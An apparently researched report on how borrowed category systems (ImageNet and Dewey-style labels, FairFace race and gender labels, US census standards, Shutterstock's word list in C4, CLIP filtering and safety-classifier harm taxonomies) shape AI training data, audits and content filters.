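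Retrieval discards ImageNet's category names but finds more pictures like the ones ImageNet chose. A photograph of a Bahamian in traditional costume would probably retrieve four more of people in similar clothes, even though the search doesn't use the word "Bahamian". A picture from the category "snob" would likewise retrieve pictures of people who look like the person in it, without passing the insult to the model. This process can therefore pass on stereotyped pictures more easily than insulting words.

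*DINOv3* (2025) relies less on seeds. Its developers grouped images from public Instagram posts by visual similarity and sampled across the groups, which gave them 1,689 million images without a human list of concepts. They write that this "guarantees a balanced coverage of all visual concepts appearing on the web", which is too strong, because Instagram users do not photograph everything on the web. They also kept a retrieval step like DINOv2's to cover subjects useful for later tasks.

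*Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a similar process with a pool of two billion pictures and seeds that include two versions of ImageNet. The dataset also contains 13.15 million pictures taken directly from the larger version. The full ImageNet had about a million more pictures than that, and its person subtree had about 1.2 million. The developers therefore probably used a later release, from which ImageNet's team had removed most of the pictures of people. If so, that correction reached a new model simply because its developers downloaded the current version.

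### Dewey's numbers on web pages

Developers of language models face the same problem with text. In *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), Hojel, Pust and colleagues at Essential AI labeled 23.6 billion web pages by subject, page type, difficulty and quality so that others could select the kinds they wanted. The subject labels come from the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain scheme that resembles the Dewey Decimal system.

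The collection had too many pages for people to label, so the researchers had Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fairly large language model, label 104.6 million of them. They then trained a model about one-sixtieth its size to reproduce those labels. The smaller model labelled the whole collection in about a week on 512 processors. A page can have a second subject label if one does not cover it.

John Mark Ockerbloom, who runs The Online Books Page, wrote the Free Decimal Correspondence because OCLC owns the copyright on Dewey's current wording. In *About the Free Decimal Correspondence*, on his site Everybody's Libraries, he explains that he started from Dewey's 1922 edition because its copyright had expired. He then added newer subjects such as computer science, looked at where libraries currently shelve their books, and matched his terms to Library of Congress headings where he could. He made his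 latest release in August 2010 and did not plan to maintain the scheme long term. He also wrote that he did not think decimal numbers were the best way to browse by subject.

The appendix to *Essential-Web v1.0* lists the ten main classes, including "Religion" as number 2, and refers readers elsewhere for the subdivisions. Essential AI's *Essential-Web*, the page that accompanies the data, recommends LibraryThing's online guide to the numbers. LibraryThing's *MDS 200.006* follows Dewey's standard order, which assigns 22 to 28 to the Bible and Christianity and 29 to all other religions. It also labels 20, the general number for religion, "The Bible & Christianity", though another LibraryThing page calls it "Religion". The wording is LibraryThing's own, but Ockerbloom intended his numbers to refer to the same subjects as Dewey's.

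These labels have no effect until somebody filters with them. A developer who keeps every page in class 2 gets religions in whatever proportions the web has them. But a developer who tries to balance the data by taking 1,000 pages from each two-digit number from 20 to 29 copies Dewey's proportions instead, with 7,000 pages about the Bible and Christianity and only 1,000 about all other religions together.

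Most of the filters that Hojel and colleagues publish use two digits, which let a developer select Christian denominations (28) but not separate Islam from Judaism or Buddhism. A third digit separates Islam from Judaism, but not Buddhism from Hinduism.

The third digit is also less reliable. Hojel and colleagues compared the small model's labels with those of stronger language models, using a score where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The score was 0.81 for two digits and 0.63 for three. These are averages over all subjects, so the figures for religion could differ. But a developer who wants pages about Islam has to use the less reliable three-digit labels, while two digits are enough to find pages about Christian denominations. Human labellers might not be more consistent. In a test with six of them, each agreed more with the language models than with the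 other people.

Hojel and colleagues offer no filter for religion, so these examples are hypothetical, but one of their filters does inherit a library's arrangement. To collect medical pages, it requires one subject label in medicine (61) and another in medicine or one of six science divisions, such as chemistry or biology. Psychology is in class 1 with philosophy, as in Dewey, so the filter rejects a page on depression labelled medicine and psychology but can accept a page labelled medicine and zoology. This rule is suitable if the researchers wanted only biomedical text, as they may have. Someone who used the filter to teach a model about health in general would lose much of the writing on mental health, and could fix this by adding psychology (15) to the permitted labels.

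The filters work well for their stated purpose. The researchers took a language model already trained on 320 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained it on 80 billion more from each selection. The medical data gave results 8.6 percent better than the best comparable public dataset, and the science and technology data 24.5 percent better. The mathematics data gave results 8 percent worse than a specialised dataset. A developer can write such a filter in minutes, so the labels will probably attract users who never look up how the scheme divides its subjects.

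### Wikidata categories and catalogue records

Meta's SAM 3, a model that finds and outlines the objects named in a short phrase, relies on a much larger hierarchy built from Wikidata, a public database of facts that volunteers edit. According to *SAM 3* (2025), the developers chose high-level categories such as "Human" and "Mammals" by hand and automatically included everything beneath them. This gave them 22.4 million entries, which they sorted into 17 main groups and 72 smaller ones. They used the hierarchy to find concepts their data lacked and to generate phrases that do not apply to a picture, so that the model would learn to reject them.

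The developers could review 17 groups, or 72, in an afternoon, but reading all 22.4 million entries at five seconds each would take one person about 15 years of full-time work. An error or an insult deep in Wikidata's hierarchy could easily have gone unnoticed. Its effect might be slight, since the developers used the hierarchy to help manage the training data, not to supply the model's answers. Wikidata also covers far more kinds of things than WordNet, which is a good reason to use it for finding gaps.

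Staff at the Library of Congress are testing a tool that reuses old categories more directly. They converted the text of about 20.3 million catalogue records into lists of numbers. When a new book has no subject headings, the tool finds the most similar records and offers their headings to the cataloguer, who can reuse or change them. Newsroom America's *Library of Congress Turns 20 Million Catalog Records Into AI Vectors* (2026) reports that staff have tried the tool inside the Library's cataloguing software.

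The Library points out that the tool copies headings from real records, so "there is no risk in generating false or hallucinated subject headings". This is an advantage over a chatbot, which can invent a heading that looks official. But a real heading can still be outdated, offensive or wrong for the book. If earlier cataloguers usually put books about a group under one heading, the tool will tend to suggest that heading for similar new books, and every accepted suggestion makes the next one more likely. A cataloguer still makes the decision, and the Library could reduce the problem by checking each suggestion against its current authority records.

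When the project's staff placed seven million Wikipedia articles on the same map as the catalogue, the two overlapped heavily, but Wikipedia had many more biographies of individual athletes. A concept list drawn from only one of these sources would have the same gaps as that source.

### Measuring the effect on a model

The reuse of old categories is well documented in all these cases, but nobody appears to have measured whether it puts a value judgment into a finished model. The tests of MetaCLIP and Essential-Web measure accuracy on classification, search, mathematics, programming and similar tasks. Even the geographic tests of MetaCLIP 2 measure only whether a model recognizes objects and places, and a model could do that perfectly while associating some groups of people with crime. The comparison of training datasets by Ghate and colleagues did measure bias, but it cannot isolate the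 effect of a concept list.

The missing experiment is feasible because Meta has published MetaCLIP's code. Researchers could select two training sets from the same pool of captions, one with the full list and one without the person categories that ImageNet's reviewers judged unsafe. They could then train identical models on the two sets and give both the association tests that Ghate and colleagues used. For text, they could follow the design of Hojel and colleagues and continue training copies of one language model on two samples of religious pages, one with equal numbers from each two-digit class and one with the web's proportions. They could then compare how the two versions describe Buddhists or Muslims.

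The first experiment might well find little effect. The unsafe categories make up at most 1,593 of the 500,000 entries, and other words would also select many of the same captions. The religion experiment changes the data much more, because equal sampling gives Christian pastoral practice as many pages as Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism combined.

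## Race and gender categories in image datasets

Tests for racial or gender bias in a model also depend on labels, and their results can be no more reliable than those labels. To compare CLIP's answers for Black and White faces, OpenAI needed faces that someone had already labeled by race. It used the labels in FairFace, whose race categories started as a list from the US Census Bureau.

### Who assigned the labels

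Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built FairFace to correct the heavy majority of white faces in earlier datasets. They began with the Census Bureau's groups: White, Black, Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander, Native American, and Latino. They then separated Middle Eastern, East Asian, Southeast Asian, and Indian people because these groups "look clearly distinct", and dropped Pacific Islanders and Native Americans because they found very few pictures of them, which left seven groups. Federal statistics at the time treated Latino as an ethnicity that included people of any race, but Kärkkäinen and Joo treated it as a race that people could judge from a face.

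Since 1997, U.S. federal agencies have preferred to let people state their own race. The people in FairFace's 108,501 pictures did not choose their own labels. Instead, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at each face, some only 50 pixels wide, and chose a race, a gender and an age group. If at least two agreed, their answer became the label. If all three differed, three more workers tried, and the researchers discarded the picture if those three also disagreed. The researchers then trained a model on the labels and rechecked by hand the pictures where the model's prediction differed from the workers' label.

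The recheck catches careless mistakes, but a model trained on the workers' answers also learns the mistakes they share. If most workers label Sardinians as Latino, the model will probably do the same, and nobody will recheck those pictures because the model's labels match the workers'.

UTKFace has about 20,000 faces from two earlier collections and the web. Kärkkäinen and Joo warn that web searches for phrases such as "Asian boy" may return only stereotypical faces or celebrities. According to UTKFace's documentation, a program estimated each person's age, gender and race, and a human annotator checked the estimates. The race categories are White, Black, Asian, Indian and "Others", which the documentation says includes groups such as Middle Eastern people. Kärkkäinen and Joo instead count Middle Eastern people as White in their comparison of datasets, so specialists can disagree about whom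 a one-word category covers.

CelebA, a dataset of about 200,000 pictures of celebrities, has no race labels. A commercial labelling company marked each picture for 40 yes-or-no attributes taken from everyday descriptions of people. Gender is recorded as a single attribute, "Male", so women are marked "no". Another attribute is "Attractive", an explicit value judgment. *FineFACE* (2024) describes all three datasets as standard fairness benchmarks, and the CelebA attributes it tests include "chubby" and "narrow eyes".

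Researchers keep using these labels, sometimes reluctantly. *Beyond Algorithmic Bias* (2021) used UTKFace to audit Google's image search but acknowledged that this raised a serious ethical concern. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024) used FairFace to test how well newer models name a person's race, gender and age. A high score on such a test means that the model's labels match the crowd workers' labels.

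### Whether datasets agree about race

Khan and Fu (2021), in *One Label, One Billion Faces*, tested whether datasets with the same race categories apply them the same way. They compared four face datasets, FairFace, BFW, RFW and LAOFIW, which all have labels for Black, White, Asian and South Asian people. For each dataset, they trained a classifier of the same design on 80 percent of the faces. They reasoned that each classifier would learn the unwritten rules its dataset's annotators used to assign race, so comparing the four classifiers' predictions for the same face would reveal differences between those rules.

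Every classifier matched the labels in other datasets less often than those in the dataset it was trained on. The classifier trained on BFW matched 90.3 percent of BFW's labels but an average of 72.2 percent in the other datasets. The classifier trained on FairFace dropped only from 85.7 to 81.0 percent. The datasets' labels are therefore consistent for most faces but differ for a large minority.

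A classifier might fail on another dataset simply because it has never seen similar faces. To check this, Khan and Fu split each dataset into thirds and trained a classifier on each third. They measured agreement with a chance-corrected score, where 1 means perfect agreement. Except for LAOFIW, the three classifiers from one dataset agreed with each other more than the four classifiers trained on full datasets did, although each had much less training data. On BFW's faces, for example, the three classifiers' average score was 0.716, compared with 0.673 for the four.

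Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets have conflicting labeling rules. This is only partly convincing, because thirds of one dataset also draw on the same sources of photographs and so have the same gaps. Two datasets with identical labeling rules but photographs from different websites could produce a similar result.

The disagreements, however, were concentrated on particular people. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, and some people got the same race in almost every picture while others repeatedly got conflicting labels. People in the second group will keep getting conflicting labels even if a researcher adds more photographs of them.

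Khan and Fu also collected pictures of eight ethnic groups, two from the region associated with each race category.

| Race category | Agreement on the category | Ethnic group with more agreement | Ethnic group with less agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.78 | Gambian, 0.89 | Ethiopian, 0.58 |
| Asian | 0.73 | Korean, 0.96 | Filipino, 0.47 |
| South Asian | 0.645 | Bengali, 0.70 | Balochi, 0.35 |
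| White | 0.615 | Icelandic, 0.94 | Sardinian, 0.49 |

They interpret the gaps as evidence of stereotypes, since the classifiers label Icelanders as White more reliably than Sardinians. The scores are imprecise, with only 27 to 49 pictures per group, but the gaps are large in all four regions. They also suspect that agreement on the Black category is high because the datasets contain a narrow range of Black people. If so, a company could report equal accuracy for Black and White faces after testing on very few Ethiopians.

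FairFace's White faces had an agreement of 0.44, the lowest of any category in any of the datasets. This may help explain why CLIP so often got their race wrong, since other annotators might have put some of them in a different category.

### Gender as something a stranger can see

Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues surveyed 92 face databases in *How We've Taught Algorithms to See Identity* (2020). They found that the databases' creators rarely defined race or gender or explained how annotators chose the labels. Khan and Fu draw on this survey when they describe researchers as either taking races for granted or following an "I know it when I see it" approach.

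Image datasets usually have two gender categories. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) defines gender classification as assigning male and female labels, but says "sex" would be the more appropriate word. Changing the word does not help much, because a photograph of a face cannot establish a person's sex either, and annotators still have to guess from hair, make-up and bone structure.

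Os Keyes's *The Misgendering Machines* (2018) reviewed research on automatic gender recognition and found that nearly all of the papers treated gender as binary, and most treated it as fixed and physiological. Keyes argues that these systems fail transgender people because of how the systems define gender, so more training data will not fix the problem. Standard accuracy scores can hide this failure. If an annotator labels a trans man "female", a classifier that misgenders him as "female" is scored as correct. For a nonbinary person, one of a binary classifier's two possible answers is scored as correct even though both are wrong.

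*Facing Identity* (2024) cites work by Scheuerman and colleagues in which computer systems gave users labels that did not match their own identities. Such mismatches could cause gender dysphoria, the distress people feel when their gender differs from how their body or others define it. The paper also describes Giggle, an app that analysed users' faces and admitted only those it classified as women, so a woman it misclassified would be shut out.

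### Why auditors want the categories anyway

The best argument for keeping such labels comes from *Gender Shades* (2018), an audit that used them. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and tested gender classifiers sold by Microsoft, IBM and Face++ on them. The error rate reached 34.7 percent for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8 percent for lighter-skinned men.

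An overall accuracy figure can hide such a gap. Suppose a test has 1,000 faces, of which 100 belong to darker-skinned women, and a classifier is wrong about 35 percent of them and 1 percent of everyone else. Its 44 mistakes give it an overall accuracy of 95.6 percent. Only someone who has labelled the faces by skin tone and gender can discover that 35 of those mistakes were about darker-skinned women, who are one-tenth of the people in the test. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the audit a year later, all three companies had considerably reduced their error rates for darker-skinned women.

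Keyes's objection still applies, because the audit used male and female labels and encouraged companies to improve a kind of product that Keyes thinks they should not build. But the audit's figures are just as useful to someone who wants the product withdrawn. The National Research Council's *Spotlight on Heterogeneity* (1996) described the same conflict in official statistics. It observed that "equality cannot be ascertained without measurement", but critics say measuring may strengthen the distinctions people hope to reduce.

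Khan and Fu cite two responses to this problem. Benthall and Haynes recommend replacing racial categories, because using them may reinforce them. Hanna and colleagues reply that nobody can ignore these categories, because the race others perceive a person to be affects that person's life. Their reply is also the best defence of letting strangers assign the labels. A security guard who follows a customer around a shop because of how the customer looks is acting on the race the guard perceives. A stranger's guess is suitable evidence for studying that kind of treatment, but the label should be "perceived race", and in most datasets it is only "race".

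### Removing labels, asking people and measuring skin

In February 2020, Google's Cloud Vision service stopped labelling people "man" or "woman" and began using "person" instead. Google explained that a person's appearance does not reveal their gender. The change prevents the service from misgendering anyone with those labels, and most customers probably lost little. Like merging ImageNet's narrow labels, it doesn't necessarily remove the distinction between men and women from the model's features. Kärkkäinen and Joo reported in 2019 that most commercial providers had already stopped offering race classifiers.

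A company can remove gender labels from its product but keep them in its test data. This would avoid much of the conflict between Keyes and the auditors, because customers could not use the service to sort people by gender, but the company could still check whether it worked worse for women. If the company also deleted the labels from its test data, it would have no direct way to check this.

Sony AI's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (2025), has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants agreed to take part, received payment, and reported their own pronouns and ancestry. These self-reported labels are better evidence of identity than a crowd worker's guess. But the method is expensive, and researchers cannot use it on photographs of strangers from the web, which is partly why FairFace has ten times as many pictures.

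Self-reporting also works badly if the list has no suitable answer. The race question in the 2020 US census had no Hispanic or Latino option. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Revisions to OMB's Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2024), 43.5 percent of people who identified as Hispanic or Latino, more than 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified only as "Some Other Race".

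Buolamwini and Gebru sorted faces by skin type instead of race, using a six-point scale that dermatologists developed to describe how skin reacts to sunlight. Kärkkäinen and Joo object that lighting changes how skin looks in photographs, that one person's skin colour varies over time, and that skin colour is a single dimension while race has many. In their measurements, they could not distinguish East Asian from White faces by skin colour.

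These are good reasons not to use skin colour as a substitute for race. They matter less when testing whether a camera or a model handles dark skin badly, because skin colour is then the thing to measure and controlled lighting solves much of the problem. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) notes that other researchers later used a program to give each FairFace picture one of two skin-tone labels. This takes little effort, but two categories are very coarse, and the program has to work from ordinary Flickr photographs with uncontrolled lighting.

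### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act also treats labelling a dataset differently from classifying people. Since 2 February 2025, it has banned systems that use biometric data, such as a face, to categorise individuals and infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so researchers may still label faces by race to check whether a dataset is balanced. Whether faces gathered from the web were acquired lawfully is a difficult question.

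The list does not include gender. The ban would stop an app from using faces to work out which customers are Black, but it would not stop Giggle's check, although other laws might. It does not cover most of what Keyes criticises.

### The US federal standard since 1977

The official list that FairFace started from has changed twice since the government first issued it.

| | 1977 | 1997 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
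| Minimum categories | Four races, plus Hispanic origin | Five races, plus Hispanic or Latino | Seven, all treated alike |
| Middle Eastern and North African people | White | White | Separate category |
| More than one answer | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who decides | For people of mixed origin, recognition by their community | Self-identification preferred | Self-report wherever possible |

The Office of Management and Budget's *Race and Ethnic Standards for Federal Statistics and Administrative Reporting* (1977) assigned people of mixed origin to the category that best matched their "recognition in [their] community". That rule is closer to FairFace's method than today's rule is. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) explains that the 1997 revision split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into two categories and made self-identification the preferred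 method. The 1997 revision also let people choose more than one race, after a campaign led mostly by white mothers of children with Black fathers.

For the 2024 revision, officials relied heavily on a 2015 experiment with 1.2 million housing units. When a single question covered both race and ethnicity, far fewer Hispanic people chose "Some Other Race". The experiment also helped set the boundaries of the new Middle Eastern or North African category. Several members of the public wanted it to mention Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese, but most people from those groups had not chosen the category when they could, so the Office of Management and Budget did not list them. Drawing a boundary from how people classify themselves is much better than deciding which groups look distinct.

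The tests also showed that answers are sensitive to wording. Officials had planned to add a note saying that people could report more than one group, but fewer people chose several answers when they saw the note, so the office dropped it. In interviews, about half of the people who had earlier described themselves as both Latino and Black chose only Hispanic or Latino on the combined question, a problem that remains unsolved.

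The 2024 standard encourages staff to use only the broad categories when they have to judge a person's race by looking. FairFace asked crowd workers to make a finer distinction, between East Asians and Southeast Asians, from photos.

In late 2026, the 2024 standard is still officially in force, but its future is doubtful. In September 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (2025) confirmed that the revisions "continue to be in effect" but gave agencies more time to adopt them, until 28 September 2029 according to DCI Consulting's *Deadline for Federal Agencies to Adopt Changes to Race Categories Extended*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) reported that in December 2025 an official publicly confirmed for the first time that the administration might not use the new categories.

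In May 2026, the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the revised race and ethnicity standards in the 2027 American Community Survey and returned to the 1997 version, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026). In September, the bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026) proposed a "colorblind" count for 2030, without questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race". The proposal drew nearly 150,000 comments, as The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) reported. The bureau has until 1 April 2027 to tell Congress which topics the census will cover, according to the campaign group Hands Off Our Census (2026).

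The bureau argues mainly on constitutional grounds that the census exists to divide seats in Congress among the states, and that this does not require knowing anyone's race. The Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by the budget office's current director, makes a broader case against the 2024 standard, calling it a more elaborate apparatus for sorting citizens by race. On the other side, MALDEF (2026), a Latino civil rights organisation, says it needs reliable census data to win voting rights cases.

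The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) uses heart disease to show what the country could lose without these data. In 2023, heart disease killed about 85,000 Black Americans and 520,000 White Americans. Although more White people died, the death rate is 21 percent higher among Black people, which nobody could calculate without knowing the size of each group. Official categories may still entrench race, but removing them can hide a disparity without reducing it.

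### Comparing figures before and after a change

The census classified 2.9 percent of Americans as multiracial in 2010 and 10.2 percent in 2020. Starr and Pao (2024), in *The Multiracial Complication*, show that much of this increase, which newspapers called a "multiracial boom", was not real. A large annual survey by the Census Bureau had put the share at 3.4 percent in 2019.

The Census Bureau kept the names of its race categories but started asking people who ticked White or Black to list their origins too. A program then added a race if an origin did not match the box. Someone who ticked only White and wrote "Argentina" was counted as both White and "some other race". In the annual survey, the number of Hispanic people counted only as White fell by about two-thirds between 2019 and 2021. If more people had really been identifying as multiracial, the increase should have been largest among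 the young, but the multiracial count rose by almost 700 percent among people aged 65 and over. The bureau did not publish what the totals would have been under the old method, so Starr and Pao had to estimate the effect indirectly.

The 2024 standard would cause another break by moving Middle Eastern and North African people out of the White category. The official White population would shrink even if no one left the country or changed how they identify. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026) reports estimates of this group's size from 3.1 to 5.2 million, depending on whether researchers use ancestry, race or other characteristics. Statisticians can measure such a break by collecting answers under both standards for a while. The Census Bureau planned such an experiment for its monthly population survey from November 2025, according to The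 Census Project's *Federal Register Notice on the Current Population Survey and SPD15* (2025).

Changing the categories can also change a model's measured error rates. Suppose a face classifier is wrong about 2 percent of European faces and 10 percent of Middle Eastern faces, and the "White" category in a test set is nine-tenths European and one-tenth Middle Eastern. The error rate for White faces is then 2.8 percent. If someone moves the Middle Eastern faces to their own category, the error rate for White faces falls to 2 percent, and the model seems to have improved even though it hasn't changed. Anyone who revises the labels can prevent this mistake by keeping the old ones and reporting the results under both.

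## Word lists and harm categories in content filters

Developers filter web pages before training, and many also filter requests and replies when people use the finished model. The labels in these filters affect what the model learns and what it may say.

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words with a rule for what happens when a text contains one. A more elaborate filter uses a classifier, which scores each text for harm categories such as fraud or self-harm and flags it if a score passes a threshold. Both depend on somebody's decision about what counts as harmful, and developers often borrow that decision from people who made it for another purpose.

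### From Shutterstock's search box to C4

The best-documented word list comes from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock pictures. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* explains that the company used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations. The staff call the contents subjective and say they asked of each word, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" A company has little to lose by answering cautiously, since a user who gets no suggestion can still type the whole word.

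Researchers at Google then used Shutterstock's list to build C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, a dataset for training language models. They started with web pages collected in April 2019 and removed fragments, placeholder text and non-English pages. They also deleted every page that contained any word on the list.

*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compares C4 with a version made without the list. That version has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens, while C4 has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text, so the deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the pages that remained.

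The one-match rule probably explains part of this difference. If a listed word appeared at random once in every 10,000 words, a 400-word page would have a 4 percent chance of containing it, and a 5,000-word page would have a 39 percent chance, so long articles are more likely to be deleted even if they are no more offensive than short ones.

### What the list removed

Dodge and colleagues took 100,000 of the deleted pages and used a program to sort them into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen of the groups, containing 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

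Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were more likely to be deleted than pages that mentioned a race or ethnicity. When the researchers read a sample of deleted pages, 22 percent of those with the word "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" were not offensive or sexual. Several of these inoffensive pages were about same-sex relationships, including marriage. Most of the deleted pages with these two words were ones the list's users wanted removed, but the list also deleted a good deal of ordinary writing about gay people.

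The differences between dialects were larger. The researchers estimated each page's dialect with a program trained on 60 million tweets and census data. The list removed 42 percent of pages in African American English and 32 percent in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2 percent in White-aligned English and 7.2 percent in other varieties.

The dialect program relies on vocabulary, so a word on the list may also lead it to classify a page as African American English. One listed word, for example, is a slur that some Black speakers have reclaimed. This overlap could raise the measured removal rate, although the pages are missing from C4 either way.

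The list also cannot explain most of the dialect's absence. Only 0.07 percent of C4's pages are in African American English, and since the list removed 42 percent of the pages in that dialect, the share without it would still have been only about 0.1 percent. The main causes may be the choice of web pages, the other filters or the program's poor recognition of the dialect outside Twitter.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using such lists. They expect models trained on the filtered text to work poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train models with and without the list to test this.

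In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) applied the same list to web pages from August 2024 and counted the named people it removed. They used a milder rule that deleted only the sentence containing the listed word. They also tested other filters, including a list of hate-speech terms and a filter that keeps pages resembling those Reddit users had recommended. In the table, "post-colonial" covers people from former colonies and certain minorities in Western countries.

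| Share of mentions removed | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Hate-speech list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Resemblance to recommended pages | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

Shutterstock's list removed mentions of women almost twice as often as mentions of men. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, but their figures support this only for some filters. Women accounted for 21.5 percent of mentions before filtering and 21.2 percent after filtering with Shutterstock's list. The resemblance filter removed far more text and raised women's share to 24.7 percent.

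### Word lists in newer datasets

Several large open datasets now check web addresses for banned words instead of searching the text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a 15-trillion-token collection whose developers tested C4's rules and adopted most of them. The paper does not name the bad-word list among these rules, and the developers excluded adult sites by address. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes removing pages whose addresses contained banned words or word fragments, which made up about 1 percent of the pool.

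A filter that checks web addresses instead of page text won't reject a medical article for using a listed word in its text, but it can make other mistakes. *FLUX* (2026) uses three lists for addresses. A word on the first list counts only if it stands alone, a word on the second counts anywhere in the address, and the third requires two matches. If "sex" were on the second list, the filter would reject every address containing "Essex".

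Shutterstock's list is still in use. A German language model described in *From Data to Device* (2026) was trained on text filtered with the list's German and English versions, but its developers deleted a page only if the proportion of listed words was too high. C4's rule would delete a 2,000-word page for a single listed word, which is 0.05 percent of the text. The developers of the Greek model *Krikri* (2025) used a separate Greek list and required several matches. The standard processing steps for *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), a collection of openly licensed text, include a toxicity filter.

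These examples suggest that developers have kept word lists but mostly dropped the rule that did the most damage in C4. They do not show what the largest companies do. Stranisci and Hardmeier looked for harm filters in 55 technical reports and list ten models whose reports mention none, including GPT-4 and an early Claude. C4's original deletions also persist wherever developers reuse C4, which *The FineWeb Datasets* said was often included in the training data of recent models.

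### CLIP as a filter in DataComp

A filter can exclude some groups more than others without any list of bad words. Like LAION's filter, DataComp's main filter uses CLIP to score web pictures and their captions, and it keeps the top-scoring 30 percent. *Who's in and who's out?* repeated this step on 12.8 million pictures and compared the data before and after filtering.

Captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" failed the CLIP filter much more often than captions with other identity words. Dodge and colleagues had found a similar pattern in C4, but the CLIP filter was not set up to detect offensive text. One possible reason is that a photograph rarely shows a person's sexual orientation, so a caption that mentions it matches the picture less well, even when the caption is accurate.

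To study gender, the researchers ran Amazon's face-analysis program on about 11,000 pictures that each showed a single face. Pictures labelled male outnumbered those labelled female by 42.1 percent before filtering and 63.9 percent afterwards, so the female share fell from about 41 to 38 percent. Among people who looked younger than 20, however, pictures labelled female passed the filter more often than those labelled male, while the reverse was true for people who looked older.

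The study calls this "exclusion amplification", meaning that the filter removes more of the groups that were already scarce, but the results for race do not fit that description. White faces made up 66.8 percent of the pictures but passed the filter less often than Latino or Black faces, and Asian faces passed least often. The pass rate was 35 percent for Black men and 29 percent for Black women.

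Language made a larger difference. About 48 percent of the English captions passed the filter, compared with about a fifth of those in other languages, so English rose from 35.5 percent of the data to roughly 57 percent. Because CLIP was trained on English captions, the filter partly measures whether CLIP can process the caption's language.

All the group labels are estimates, and websites may write better captions for some subjects than for others, so the pass rates are good evidence of what DataComp lost but weaker evidence of why. The study also found many pictures from sexually explicit websites in the filtered data, even though DataComp has a separate filter for such material.

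### Harm categories and the law

Filters for chatbots usually sort messages into harm categories. Meta's Llama Guard, a family of models that check users' prompts and chatbots' replies, began with six categories of Meta's own. Its third version uses 13 hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that also publishes the AILuminate safety benchmark, according to *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026). Shared categories make models easier to compare, but if a harm is missing from the shared list, neither the filter nor its test will cover it.

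Many category names come from law. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) adapts ten categories from AILuminate for a benchmark. Fraud belongs to criminal law, while discrimination, defamation, privacy and intellectual property belong to other branches. Academic integrity depends on the rules of schools and universities. "Sexual content" looks more like a platform rule, since much of it is legal for adults in many countries.

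Some classifiers have a category called "illegal activities", but what it covers depends on which country's law applies. Adults can legally buy cannabis in Canada but not in Japan, so telling someone where to buy it may be harmless in Canada and help with a crime in Japan. Thailand punishes insults to its king, while American law protects most insults to a president.

Platform rules also change without any change in the law. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes 50,000 RedNotes posts that expert moderators labelled under the platform's rules on "male-female opposition". Later revisions of the rules changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

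In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) roughly measure how much safety policies differ. They used two language models to compare the labels in public benchmarks with their own company's policy. Both models marked the existing label as conflicting with the policy for about 16 percent of the items. Some of these conflicts may be labelling errors, but a classifier that perfectly followed either a benchmark's policy or the company's would still appear to make mistakes when scored against the other.

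### Classifiers that read a written policy

A traditional safety classifier learns from examples, without access to the policy it enforces. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that people label thousands of examples under a policy, and the classifier infers the rule from what the unsafe ones have in common. Changing the policy means relabelling examples and training again.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead receive a written policy with each text and reason about whether the text breaks it. A gaming forum could write a rule against posts about cheating and apply it the same day. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that built-in safety rules are often vague and outside users' control. It reports that IBM's Granite Guardian can now check for risks that users define. Mistral's Shieldstral (2026) also reads a policy, and *Nemotron 3.5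 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) includes tests with custom policies.

The accuracy of these models depends heavily on the test. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model had an F1 score of 82.9 percent on a moderation dataset from 2022. F1 combines the share of harmful texts a model catches with the share of texts it flags that are harmful. When the model had to apply several policies at once, it got all of them right for only 46.3 percent of texts. This is a strict standard, because a model that was right 86 percent of the time on each of five unrelated policies would get all five right only 47 percent of the time.

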